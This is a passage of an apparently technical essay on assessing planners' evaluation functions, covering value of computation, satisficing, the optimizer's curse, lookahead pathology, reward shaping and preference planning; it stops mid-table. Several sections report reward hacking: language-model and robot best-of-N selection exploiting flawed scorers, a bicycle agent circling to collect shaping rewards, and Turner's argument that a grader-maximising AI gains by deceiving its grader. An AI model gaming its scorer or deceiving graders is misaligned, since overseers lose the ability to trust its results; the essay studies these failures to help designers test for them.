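Planning time can also reduce the user's utility. Suppose each minute subtracts one point. A function that finds plan A in ten minutes gives the user 52 − 10 = 42, and a function that finds plan C in one minute gives 46 − 1 = 45. The faster function is better for this user despite its regret of 6. The slower one would be better only if each minute subtracted less than 6/9 of a point, or about 0.67.

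Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald used this kind of comparison to decide when a program should stop computing and act. The value of a computation is the improvement it is expected to make to the choice, minus the cost of the time it takes:

value = expected U(plan chosen afterwards) − U(current plan) − cost of time.

Suppose the planner has found plan C after one minute. If nine more minutes of search are sure to find plan A, continuing has a value of 52 − 46 − 9 = −3, so the planner should stop. If two more minutes have an even chance of finding plan A, continuing has a value of 0.5 × 6 − 2 = 1, so the planner should keep searching. If the planner already has plan A and further search could only confirm it, searching wastes time, however much it improves the estimates.

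The planner must predict these improvements before it makes them, and predicting them also takes time. Russell and Wefald therefore used simplifications, such as considering one computation at a time. A planner that does this can stop too early if two computations are useful only in combination.

A heuristic's own running time also counts against it. *Learning Admissible Heuristics via Cost Partitioning* (2026) describes learned heuristics that reduced the number of states A\* had to explore but performed worse than faster heuristics in every domain, because each evaluation took too long. Chen also found that the best settings kept the heuristic fast rather than letting it draw finer distinctions. In such cases, someone who counted only explored states would have chosen the wrong heuristics.

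Competition scores do count planning time, but they use the same limits and formulas for every task. A delay may do almost no harm overnight but a great deal when a patient needs medicine by noon. The assessor should ask the user how much delay matters, just as for fuel, and subtract the utility lost to planning time from the utility of each plan before comparing functions.

### Does the planner need the best plan?

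Regret compares the chosen plan with the best one available, and Herbert Simon's work on decision making suggests this is the wrong comparison. On a large task, nobody may be able to find the best plan in the time available. Calculating when to stop looking doesn't solve the problem, because that calculation also takes time, as does deciding how long to spend on it. Simon's alternative, satisficing, is to take the first plan that reaches a satisfactory level. With a level of 40, the delivery planner would accept A or C, whichever it found first. A satisficer wouldn't call choosing C a mistake, and would attribute the regret of 6 only to the assessor having more time than the planner.

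In *Against Optimality*, the philosopher John Pollock argues that outside small, artificial problems there is usually no best plan to compare with. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a copy of a document to either of two offices, and the first is easier to reach. Delivering to the second office and then recharging the battery may still be worth more in total than just delivering to the first, and the two plans compete because only one copy is needed. Delivering to the first office and then recharging is better still, but adding another useful errand to the rival plan can put it ahead. Almost any plan has a longer competitor that is better, so a rule that accepts only unbeaten plans would reject nearly all of them.

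Pollock argues that a robot in a complex environment can't solve this problem by comparing plans that cover everything it will ever do, because it keeps learning new facts and acquiring new goals and can't redo all its planning each time. It has to make small plans for separate purposes, and "best" has no clear meaning for those plans.

Wellman and Doyle answer Simon by using utility to define what the planner is trying to achieve, and taking limited time and computing power into account when designing how it decides. Utility can then determine which plans are satisfactory without requiring the planner to maximise it. The delivery example shows why a satisficer still needs utility to define which plans are acceptable. A threshold of 40 on the user's utility accepts A and C and rejects B and D. A threshold of 8 on the score E accepts B and C and rejects A, so a planner that stops at the first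 acceptable plan could still deliver only the mail.

This is a good reply to Simon, and an assessor can apply it by measuring the shortfall from the satisfactory level instead of the regret. With a level of 40, the shortfall is 0 for C and 32 for B, and calculating it doesn't require finding the best plan. An assessor who prefers regret can often put an upper limit on it without finding the best plan either. The relaxed plan for both deliveries uses 5 units of fuel, so no real plan can have a utility above 70 − 10 = 60. The regret of choosing C is therefore at most 14, which the assessor can work out without knowing that plan A exists.

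Wellman and Doyle's reply doesn't fully answer Pollock, because extra errands cause the same problem for a satisfactory level. Plan B followed by enough unrelated useful work would reach 40. The assessor has to fix which errands and what period the comparison covers, and give every plan the same opportunities. If recharging adds 10 points to either A or C, the totals are 62 and 56, and the difference is still 6. If recharging is worth more after plan C because C uses more fuel, the difference changes, and recharging belongs in the comparison. Pollock accepts that simply comparing expected values may work in a carefully limited setting, such as that of a mail-delivery robot.

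## Testing whether stronger search makes the choice worse

Regret on a short list of plans can be a poor guide to how a planner will perform with more computing power. Every imperfect evaluation function overrates some plans, and a planner that compares thousands of plans is more likely to find them than one that compares four. Because the planner picks the plan with the highest score, it tends to choose the overrated ones.

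### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that high scores mislead even when the estimates behind them are unbiased. Suppose a planner's estimate of each plan's value is right on average, and it picks the plan with the highest estimate. On average, that plan's true value will be no higher than its estimate, and it will usually be lower.

The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the plan that is really best. On average, the best plan's estimate equals its true value, which is at least as high as the chosen plan's true value. So, on average, the chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as its own true value.

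According to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, when plans have equal value, the average disappointment is about 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three plans and about two with 30. The disappointment is smaller when the plans' true values differ. According to Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), it is 0.54 if the true values are one standard deviation apart, and the planner then picks the best plan 73 percent of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98 percent. The original article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation.

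An overrated plan makes the user worse off only when the planner picks it over a better one. Suppose a safe plan is known to be worth 60, and every untested plan is worth 50. The untested plans' scores have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. An untested plan outscores the safe one if its error is above 10, which has a probability of 0.159. With n untested plans, the probability that at least one outscores the safe plan is 1 − 0.841ⁿ. When that happens, the user gets a plan worth 10 less.

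| Untested plans | Chance of choosing one | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 82% | 8.2 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 10.0 |

With a hundred untested plans, the highest score averages about 75, so the top-scoring plan looks 15 points better than the safe one when it is actually 10 points worse.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with what the designer knew beforehand, using Bayes' rule, and to choose by the result. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, the corrected score is

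m + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (score − m),

where m is the average value of plans of that kind, s is the standard deviation of their true values and e is the standard deviation of the errors. In the example, s is zero, so every untested plan gets a corrected score of 50 and the planner keeps the safe plan however many others it looks at. If the true values had a standard deviation of 5, an untested plan would need a raw score above 100 to displace the safe one. With a standard deviation of 10, it would need only 70.

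In that last case, a wide search is worthwhile even without the correction. The highest-scoring plan of a hundred would be worth about 68 on average, because a high score is good evidence of a plan's value when the plans' values vary as much as the errors do.

If m, s and e are right, looking at more plans can't lower the expected value of the choice, because each corrected score is the plan's expected value given everything known about it, and a further plan only adds an option. But someone has to supply these values, and if s is too large, much of the curse remains. The correction changes the choice only if the planner knows more about some plans than others. If every plan has the same m, s and e, all the scores move toward m by the same rule and stay in the same order. The correction also doesn't help with a function like E, which undervalues the medicine by the same amount in every plan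 that delivers it.

### Deeper lookahead and worse moves

Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that there are infinitely many games in which looking further ahead doesn't lead to better moves, contrary to what game programmers had long assumed. In these games, one player can force a win from any position. Where the choice of move matters, m moves are correct and n are mistakes. A program looks d moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches, with random and independent errors. It then works backward, assuming that each player picks the move that scores best for that player.

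Nau showed that for almost every evaluation function of this kind, and all but finitely many values of m and n, the chance of a correct move approaches m/(m + n) as d increases, which is no better than choosing at random. With one correct move and one mistake, the program's accuracy falls toward 50 percent unless it can search to the end of the game.

This happens because working backward discards most of the scores. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) explains that if each position has b moves, each level of the search keeps only one of every b scores, and the highest and lowest scores gradually disappear. After enough levels, all the moves tend to have the same score. The problem is worse when positions have many moves and the function has few possible values.

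Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, traced errors through a single level of the game tree. Suppose a player has two moves, and the program misjudges each resulting position 10 percent of the time. If both moves win, the program wrongly concludes that the player is losing only if it misjudges both, which happens 1 percent of the time. If one wins and one loses, the error rate is 9 percent. But if both lose, a single misjudgment makes the position look won, and the error rate rises to 19 percent. Any game that both players can win contains positions where both moves lose, so Zuckerman and colleagues expect some local pathology in every interesting game.

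Chess programs nevertheless play better when they look further ahead. The most widely accepted explanation is that neighbouring positions in chess have similar values. After a good move, most of the positions that follow are also good, so a few wrong scores don't change the result. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) tested this in simulated games and found that looking further ahead was more likely to make play worse when neighbouring positions had less similar values.

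Zuckerman and colleagues also found that deeper search sometimes made the choice worse in real games. This happened in 5.5 to 9.2 percent of positions in the chess endgames they studied and in 19.7 percent of positions in the Eight Puzzle. Deeper search still improved choices overall in the endgames, but in a modified version of kalah, an African board game, it consistently made them worse once players had enough moves to choose from.

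An assessor should judge the moves rather than the accuracy of the scores. Zuckerman and colleagues describe an experiment on the endgame of king and rook against king in which deeper search could make the scores less accurate while improving the moves. The errors were similar for all the positions compared, so they hardly affected how the positions ranked.

### Planning without an opponent

Hansson and Mayer's Eight Puzzle results showed that a planner with no opponent can gain little from deeper search. In *Thinking Too Much*, Luštrek and Bulitko found that deeper search can also make the planner's route longer. They generated 1,000 route-finding problems on five maps from a commercial computer game. Their program looked between 1 and 10 moves ahead, went to the most promising square at the edge of that area and searched again, correcting its distance estimates as it went. In 92.8 percent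 of the problems, looking one move further ahead produced a longer route for at least one search depth.

That figure overstates the problem, because a single increase among nine comparisons was enough to count. When Luštrek and Bulitko tested every square on the maps separately, without the corrections, only 3.9 percent were pathological. Much of the effect came from the program's design, which made it search less often when it looked further ahead and so gave it fewer chances to correct its estimates. When it searched after every move, the share of problems in which some deeper search produced a longer route fell to about 40 percent.

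Another of their explanations is a different form of the optimizer's curse. The program favours squares with low estimates of the remaining distance. Hansson and Mayer had argued that a larger search is more likely to include an estimate that is misleadingly low. Admissible estimates protect A\* from this, but they don't protect a program that has to move before it has found a complete route.

In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) studied UCT, a popular method that explores one line of play at a time and averages the results for each move. They built artificial games in which the player could always win with the right move. A setting called the critical rate gave the probability that each of the other moves was a losing mistake. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran UCT on each game for between 10 and 100,000 iterations.

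When all moves but the right one were mistakes, more search made UCT choose the right move less often, whatever the other settings. With a critical rate of 0.9, this happened mainly when positions had many moves and UCT spread its search widely, and with a rate of 0.5 it almost never happened.

Nguyen and Ramanujan also proved that stronger search can make the choice worse even when every position is scored perfectly. Far enough into these games, the proportion of winning positions is nearly the same after a right move as after a wrong one, so a search that spreads evenly compares two nearly equal averages. The proof requires the search to spread far more evenly than was needed to produce the effect in the experiments.

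About 40 to 50 percent of the chess positions they sampled had a critical rate above 0.9, so real games do contain such situations. But the rate changes during a game, and they left open whether UCT gets worse with more search in practice.

### Learned scorers and language models

The simplest way to use one model to choose among a language model's answers is best-of-N. The language model generates N answers to the same question, and the method returns the one that a second model, trained to judge quality, scores highest. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding that true quality commonly rises at first as N grows and then falls. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that in another 2023 experiment, results got worse once N exceeded 16. The scorer in that experiment was trained on preference data with 25 percent of the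 labels wrong, roughly the rate at which human judges disagree.

Recent experiments show the same pattern in programming, robotics and scientific questions. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compared two ways of choosing among computer programs, running them and rating them with a learned scorer. When the system ran the programs, the true reward kept rising as it chose from more of them, reaching 0.831 at 2,048, the largest number tested. With the learned scorer, the score kept rising, but the true reward peaked at about 512 programs and fell to 0.104 at 2,048.

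*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot that chose among N possible actions by predicting their results. On one group of human-safety tasks, the predictions exaggerated how strongly the robot would respond. Raising N from 30 to 75 lowered the share of tasks completed safely from 82 to 70 percent and raised the share with safety violations from 10 to 18 percent. These tasks were among those chosen because they showed the effect strongly, so they don't indicate how common it is. The search itself did not cause the problem, since with a perfect scorer, on the full set of 60 cases, considering more actions raised safe completion from 43.8 to 49.8 percent and lowered violations from 10.3 to 4.5 percent.

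A scorer may remain reliable under more search on familiar questions but not on unfamiliar ones. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) tested beam search, which uses a scorer to choose among partial solutions at each step. Beam search stayed competitive on a set of mathematics problems as its budget grew. On two sets of questions unlike those used to train the scorer, beam search's accuracy began to fall at fairly small budgets.

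*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains why quality can rise and then fall as more answers are sampled. Best-of-N returns a correct answer only if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. With few answers, average scores matter most, so quality improves if correct answers score higher on average. As the number of answers grows, the result depends more on extreme scores. If scores are normally distributed and more spread out among wrong answers, a wrong answer will almost always score highest once enough answers are sampled.

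Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the scores, with c for correct answers and w for wrong ones. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

n\* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n\* is about 7. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, it is about 3,000. A small change in the scorer can therefore determine whether a problem shows up in testing or only after the planner gets a much larger search budget. The formula is approximate and doesn't give the exact N at which quality peaks.

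By the same analysis, quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the same four kinds of curve.

### When more search still helps

More search is safe when the planner chooses plans by a criterion it can check reliably, as in the programming experiment. It is also safe if the proxy is unhackable on the set of available plans and the planner keeps its current plan when scores tie.

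Generating more candidates can help even when the checker is imperfect. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) describes a system that generates programs, keeps those that pass a check and trains a model on them. Going from 8 candidates per problem to 32 raised the model's success rate on new problems by 2.44 percentage points. But a strict check with 8 candidates beat a lax one with 32 by 1.78 points, and its advantage grew with more candidates. The differences are modest and come from only 150 problems, but the strict check did better in all eight training runs. A designer with a limited budget should probably improve the checker before adding candidates.

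Search sometimes misses a weakness that exists. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (2026) looked for an exploit in which an AI agent improves its score by making fewer claims that could turn out to be wrong. In 180 runs on six datasets, and 90 more, search never found the exploit, even under more than 100 times the pressure expected in normal use. Yet agents did make fewer claims when instructed to. The study attributes the result largely to the structure of the setup, so the result isn't strong evidence that the scorer would withstand such pressure elsewhere.

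### Should a planner look for high scores at all?

Many proposed AI designs have one component that suggests plans and another, a grader, that scores them. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks designers should abandon this approach for highly capable systems. He argues that a system motivated to get the highest possible score has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader, and that it will find some if it can consider enough plans.

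Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard, while the other cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work, so the second child gains by deceiving her. Turner expects that a capable AI system with a grader would likewise gain by deceiving the grader, and he doesn't think adding more graders or using a smarter one would solve the problem. He doesn't object to thinking of a few plans and picking the one that seems best, or to using grades during training. He would prefer a system that cares about the result directly and whose values guide which plans it thinks of.

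Critics reply that this moves the problem to an earlier stage. Somebody still has to give the system the right values, and that process can go wrong. The first child might come to value difficult work for its own sake, keep enrolling in harder courses and get worse and worse grades. Considering only a few plans doesn't guarantee safety either, because something had to select them. And a grader needn't be perfect, as long as the system can't find and exploit its errors.

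Turner's defenders answer that the two designs still differ, because a system that aims for the result has a reason to avoid its own mistakes, while one that aims for a high score benefits from the grader's mistakes. This difference is real, but it helps only if the system starts with roughly the right values.

The best-of-N experiments support Turner's claim that a search for high scores can turn up a grader's errors. But best-of-N generates its candidates without trying to fool the grader, and picking the highest score was enough to cause the harm. Changing what a system cares about would therefore not remove the problem if a flawed scorer still determined the final choice. The programming experiment also counts against abandoning graders in general, since choosing programs by executing them was still improving results at 2,048 candidates. The delivery robot's planner can only combine a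 few known actions, so testing the function is more practical than replacing the whole design.

### The search-effort test

The assessor raises the search effort in steps, for example by doubling the number of plans or iterations. At each step, the assessor records the chosen plan's score and utility, then plots both against effort. A score that keeps rising while utility levels off or falls is a warning sign. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend a similar plot of decision quality before anyone uses UCT widely in a new setting.

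Suppose the delivery planner compares a random selection of the four plans. The table gives averages over all possible selections. The last three columns show the utility of the chosen plan when the planner chooses by E, by the version of E that gives 30 points for the medicine, and by the user's utility.

| Plans compared | Score under E | Utility, choosing by E | Utility, 30 points for medicine | Utility, choosing by U |
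|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 28.0 | 41.7 | 42.7 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 17.5 | 47.5 | 50.5 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 46.0 | 52.0 |

With E, utility rises up to two plans but drops sharply at three, although the score is still rising. An assessor who stopped at two plans would conclude that E benefits from more search. Utility also declines at the end in the version with 30 points for the medicine, but only by 1.5 points, which the user might well accept. The control in the last column rises throughout, which shows that the evaluation function causes the declines, not the search.

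The utility figures must come from the user's answers or from what actually happened, and the assessor shouldn't use cases that were used to build the function. Yano and colleagues propose a way to estimate the turning point without knowing which answers are correct. Their method fits two normal distributions to the scores and assumes that the one with the higher mean belongs to the correct answers. The estimate may be a useful early warning, but it would mislead an assessor when wrong answers score higher on average.

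Small tests can miss a serious decline. If safe completion really falls from 82 to 70 percent, the expected difference is only about 1.4 standard errors with 50 trials at each setting, so chance could easily hide it. With 200 trials at each setting, it is about 2.8. For best-of-N, the assessor can save work by generating one large pool of candidates and repeatedly drawing smaller selections from it, as in the delivery table.

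The assessor should also keep testing stronger search after quality first declines, because it sometimes recovers. On one group of obstacle-avoidance tasks in the robot experiment, safe completion fell from 34 percent with 30 candidates to 14 percent with 50, then partly recovered with 75.

If no decline appears, the assessor should report how the highest search effort tested compares with the effort planned for real use. Testing a few bad plans built by hand is also worthwhile, because the function may overrate plans that the search failed to find. The highest effort tested should be well above the planned effort, because a later version of the planner may run the same function on faster hardware.

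## Repairing or replacing a function that fails

If E ranks the wrong plan first, a designer can repair E instead of abandoning it. The mildest repair is to keep using E to guide the search but choose the final plan another way. More thorough repairs change E's weights, use bounds on utility to discard unfinished plans, or write the user's preferences into the planning problem.

### Keeping the function as a guide

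Suppose the delivery planner uses E only to choose which plan to build next, and compares finished plans by the user's utility. E's order is B, C, A, D, so the best utility found so far is 8 after one plan, 46 after two and 52 after three. The planner returns plan A if it builds at least three plans, but still returns B if it stops after the first. This repair therefore needs enough search time to make up for E's bad order.

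In reinforcement learning, the guide is harder to keep separate from the objective because the program learns only from rewards. If the reward for finishing a task is rare, designers often add smaller rewards for progress, and the program is then trained to earn those too. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes two researchers who in 1998 rewarded a program for riding a bicycle toward a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

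In Klassen's simplified version, each step subtracts 1 point, reaching the goal adds 100, and each step toward the goal adds an extra 3. A step forward and a step back then add (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1 point, and the program can repeat them forever.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add such rewards without changing the best policy. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

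F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less (γ = 1 means no discounting). If the potential rises by 3 with each step toward the goal, a step forward earns an extra 3 and a step back loses 3. Going forward and back now costs 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

With γ = 1, the extra rewards along a path from s₀ to sₙ add up to

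[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last cancels. If the potential is zero wherever the task can end, every policy's total changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the policies stay in the same order. With discounting, the same terms cancel and leave γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), whose first term shrinks toward zero as the path gets longer.

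The condition about the end of the task is easy to overlook. Suppose a delivery robot learns from the user's utility, and the designer adds a potential, borrowed from E, of 10 for each goal achieved so far.

| Plan | User's utility | Total if the potential returns to zero at the end | Total if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 52 | 62 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 18 |
| C | 46 | 46 | 66 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

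In the last column, plan C beats plan A. The robot keeps 10 points for every delivery when it stops, so points the designer meant as a hint have become part of the objective.

Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary. Any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive constant, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the problem.

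A good potential is close to the best total reward still obtainable from each state, so planning heuristics are natural candidates. Klassen describes a grid world in which a program's moves go the intended way about 80 percent of the time and each step gives a reward of −1. The potential there is minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. A poor potential doesn't change which policy is best, but it can slow learning, and the guarantee doesn't cover the policy the program has learned when training stops. The guarantee also holds for a bad objective, so if the original reward favours plan B, the shaped reward will too.

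### Refitting the weights

If the planner must choose by the score itself, the designer can keep the formula and look for better numbers. Let m be the points for medicine and l the points for mail, with 1 point subtracted per unit of fuel. Each of the user's statements then becomes an inequality.

| Statement | Inequality | With E's weights (10 and 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine is better than mail, other things equal | m > l | fails |
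| Plan A is better than plan C | m − 4 > m + l − 12, so l < 8 | fails |
| Plan C is better than plan B | m + l − 12 > l − 1, so m > 11 | fails |
| Plan B is better than plan D | l − 1 > 0, so l > 1 | holds |

Any m above 11 with an l between 1 and 8 satisfies all four inequalities. The version of E with 30 points for the medicine and 10 for the mail fails only the second, which is why the planner chose plan C.

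Weights that satisfy the stated comparisons can still lead to the wrong plan in a new case. Weights of 12 and 7 give the four plans scores of 8, 6, 7 and 0, which is the right order. But if the lift breaks down and the medicine trip takes 12 units of fuel, that trip scores 0 and plan B scores 6. The planner then delivers the mail, and the user loses 36 − 8 = 28 points of utility. Asking the user about this case adds the inequality m − 12 > l − 1, which rules out 12 and 7. The user's direct answers, 30 units of fuel for the medicine and 5 for the mail, fix both weights exactly. A designer who has only comparisons should hold some of them back and check the new weights against those.

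Sometimes no weights fit the user's preferences. Suppose fetching each shoe of a pair loses 3 points, and the user prefers having both shoes fetched to neither, and neither to only one. If the left shoe earns a points and the right earns b, these preferences require a + b > 6, a < 3 and b < 3, which is impossible. The formula therefore lacks a term, and the designer should add a reward for the pair instead of continuing to adjust a and b. With many preferences, a standard linear programming solver can find suitable weights or show that there are none.

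### Discarding plans that cannot win

A correct utility function may still be hard to use, because the planner can't complete and score every possible plan. It can save work by calculating an upper bound on the utility that any completion of an unfinished plan could have. If that bound is below the utility of a plan it has already found, the planner can drop the unfinished plan. Haddawy and Hanks's inequality for comparing two unfinished plans uses the same idea.

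Suppose the delivery planner already has plan A and is considering plans that start with the mail. The robot has used 1 unit of fuel, and the relaxed plan for also delivering the medicine needs 11 more. Stopping gives a utility of 8, and continuing gives at most 70 − 24 = 46. Both are below plan A's utility of 52, so the planner can discard every plan that starts with the mail.

Williamson and Hanks (1994), in *Utility-Directed Planning*, built this method into PYRRHUS, an extension of the UCPOP planner. Each goal keeps its full value until a deadline and gradually loses value afterward, and using more of a resource never raises utility. These restrictions make the bounds possible. The earliest time a partial plan could reach a goal limits the goal's remaining value, and the resources the plan must use limit the rest of its utility.

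Williamson and Hanks tested PYRRHUS on 13 cargo-delivery problems, turning each into a family of optimization problems by varying the deadlines, the cost of resources and the weights. They wrote six sets of search rules for the ordinary version, in which any plan that reaches the goal will do. According to Haddawy and Hanks, these goal-directed rules generally sped up the search for the best plan more than the search for any plan that reaches the goal. The rules led quickly to a fairly good plan, and the planner could then use that plan's utility to discard weaker candidates.

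When the deadline was so early that every plan would miss it, finding the best plan was sometimes easier than finding any plan. When the deadline was late enough for any minimal plan to meet it, finding the best plan was consistently harder. A likely reason is that with an early deadline every delay lowers a plan's utility, so the bounds separate the candidates sooner. Speed is therefore not always a reason to reject utility functions, though 13 problems from one domain can't show how many problems this applies to.

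PYRRHUS assumes that actions always have their expected effects. DRIPS, a planner that Haddawy developed with others, handles uncertainty by grouping similar actions into abstract ones. In the tomato example, one road to the farm takes 30 minutes and uses a gallon of fuel. The other takes 15 minutes, or 45 if there is construction, and uses half a gallon. The abstract action "go to the farm" therefore takes 15 to 45 minutes and uses between half a gallon and a gallon.

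An abstract plan built from such actions has a range of expected utilities. DRIPS replaces abstract actions with more specific ones, which can only narrow the range, and drops a plan once the top of its range falls below the bottom of another's. It calculated the exact expected utility of 12 of the 41 possible plans, which Haddawy and Hanks report as a pruning rate of 71 percent. In a larger medical domain, with more than 6,000 plans, the rate rose to 89 percent, which still left several hundred plans to evaluate, and DRIPS clearly outperformed a standard branch-and-bound program.

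The method never discards the best plan if the bounds are correct, but the designer has to supply a utility function with enough structure to calculate those bounds. In Haddawy and Hanks's model, each goal needs one function for timing and another for partial success. The resources need at least one more function, and n goals need n + 1 weights. The two deliveries therefore need at least five functions and three weights, in addition to the model's independence assumptions.

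Bounds on the wrong function make things worse. Under E, plan B scores 9 and no plan that starts with the medicine can score more than 8, so a planner using E's bounds would discard plan A without finishing it.

### Turning soft goals into ordinary costs

Designers can also put the user's preferences into the problem file, so that the lowest-cost plan is also the best one for the user. A plan may leave a soft goal unachieved, but it then loses that goal's value. Keyder and Geffner (2009) showed in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* that a planner needs no special support for such goals, because a program can rewrite the problem as an ordinary one with compulsory goals and action costs.

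For each soft goal, the program adds a compulsory dummy goal and two actions that can achieve it. "Collect" has no cost but requires that the plan has achieved the soft goal. "Forgo" is available only if the plan hasn't achieved it, and its cost equals the soft goal's value. An "end" action separates the real plan from these two actions, so the planner can't collect a goal and then undo it.

In the delivery example, the medicine is worth 30 units of fuel and the mail 5.

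| Plan | Fuel | Medicine | Mail | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | collect, 0 | forgo, 5 | 9 |
| B | 1 | forgo, 30 | collect, 0 | 31 |
| C | 12 | collect, 0 | collect, 0 | 12 |
| D | 0 | forgo, 30 | forgo, 5 | 35 |

Each total is 35 minus the plan's value to the user (26, 4, 23 and 0). In general, the new cost equals the combined value of all the soft goals minus the plan's net value. The combined value is the same for every plan, so the lowest-cost plan is always the most valuable one. A\* now returns plan A with any admissible heuristic.

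The same method covers penalties for conditions the user wants to avoid, and rewards for combinations such as a pair of shoes. Keyder and Geffner fix in advance the order in which the planner collects or forgoes goals, because ten goals could otherwise be handled in more than 3.6 million orders, all with the same cost.

The rewriting method was tested on problems from the 2008 planning competition. Among planners that guarantee the best plan, the competition winner had solved 71 of 180 problems in their original form, and an ordinary cost-based planner solved 78 in the rewritten form. These results are weaker evidence for rewriting than they seem, because the planner that gained most had previously used a crude method that solved the problem separately for roughly every subset of soft goals, and its search algorithm also changed. Another planner, Mips-XXL, solved 55 of the original problems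 but only 50 of the rewritten ones.

The results for planners without that guarantee are much more convincing. LAMA, a cost-based planner, found the best plan or tied for it on 97 of 110 rewritten problems. The best of the three planners designed for soft goals did so on 34 of the original problems.

Benton, Do and Kambhampati (2008), in *Anytime Heuristic Search for Partial Satisfaction Planning*, had found the opposite when they compared two versions of their own planner. The version that handled soft goals directly worked better than the one that rewrote them as costs. Keyder and Geffner reply that the cost-based version lacked the fixed order and used an uninformative heuristic, which led it to give up every soft goal. This explanation seems right, since LAMA did so well on rewritten problems, and a designer should try rewriting first.

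Benton and colleagues are more persuasive about another shortcut, choosing which goals to pursue before planning starts. In their example, a truck carries three packages and four places each need one. A program that selects all four goals and makes them compulsory can't find any plan. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (2025) suggests a way to catch this error by querying the set of possible plans for the largest set of soft goals that a plan can achieve.

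### Planners that work with preferences directly

Rewriting works best for goals about the final state. If the user also has preferences about the course of the plan, the planner must track them as it searches, and ordinary heuristics give it little guidance. Coles and Coles (2013), in *Searching for Good Solutions in Goal-Dense Search Spaces*, explain that when every goal is soft, every state counts as a goal state, so the estimated distance to a goal is always zero.

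Their planner instead makes several estimates for each state, each pairing a number of steps with the value the plan would give up. With the delivery robot at the depot, a plan would give up 35 with no steps, 30 with one step (mail), 5 with one step (medicine) or nothing with two. If the planner already has plan B, a new plan must give up less than 30, and the closest such result is one step away. As the planner finds better plans, this limit falls and the estimated distance rises.

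PPLAN, the planner that Bienvenu and colleagues built for their preference language LPP, uses an evaluation function that gives an unfinished plan the score it would get if it went on to satisfy every preference it still could. Lower scores are better in LPP. Before Claire has eaten, her food score is 0, because she might still have spaghetti. If she prefers never to drive while it snows, her score for that preference is 0 until she drives in snow, and from then on it is 1, the worst possible.

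This optimistic score never makes an unfinished plan look worse than it could turn out to be, so it is an admissible heuristic. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that PPLAN returns the best plan within a chosen maximum number of actions. PPLAN needs this limit because it doesn't check whether Claire can get spaghetti, and could otherwise keep extending a hopeless plan forever.

In 55 of 60 dinner problems, PPLAN explored fewer states than either of two searches that ignored preferences, even though those searches were given the best score beforehand and could stop as soon as they found it. But PPLAN can't discard a plan because of a poor score, since every alternative might turn out worse. On one problem it explored 51,753 states. Simple rules, such as never driving twice in a row, cut this to 8,157. Bienvenu and colleagues say that PPLAN was too slow to compete with the best preference planners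 of its time.

In *On Planning with Preferences in HTN*, Sohrabi and McIlraith (2009) extended the approach to planners that break large tasks into smaller ones. Their planner, HTNPREF, also accepts preferences about how to break tasks down, such as arranging transport before accommodation. They tested it on 24 travel and logistics problems against SHOP2, which had to generate every possible plan before the best could be picked. SHOP2 was faster only on the easiest problem in each domain, and it reached the 15-minute limit on six problems that HTNPREF solved in under four minutes. Because generating every plan is a very weak baseline, these results show that the evaluation function guides the search, but not that HTNPREF is fast by other standards.

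Oversubscription planning, which is planning with soft goals under a fixed budget, is still an active field. *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* (Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya, 2026) studies what to do when the budget shrinks after someone has approved a plan. In space operations, for instance, skipping a few commands may be safer than sending a new sequence that nobody has checked. If the delivery robot has approval for plan C but only 10 units of fuel, the best it can do by deleting steps is plan A, which delivers the medicine and stops. Deciding whether deleting steps can reach a given utility within the budget is NP-complete. The paper still solves the problem exactly, and integer programming did better than an oversubscription planner. A general planner is therefore not the best tool for this narrow task, even when the preferences are already in the problem.

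### Choosing a repair

A designer should make the smallest change that deals with the fault the tests have found.

| Fault | Repair | What the designer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
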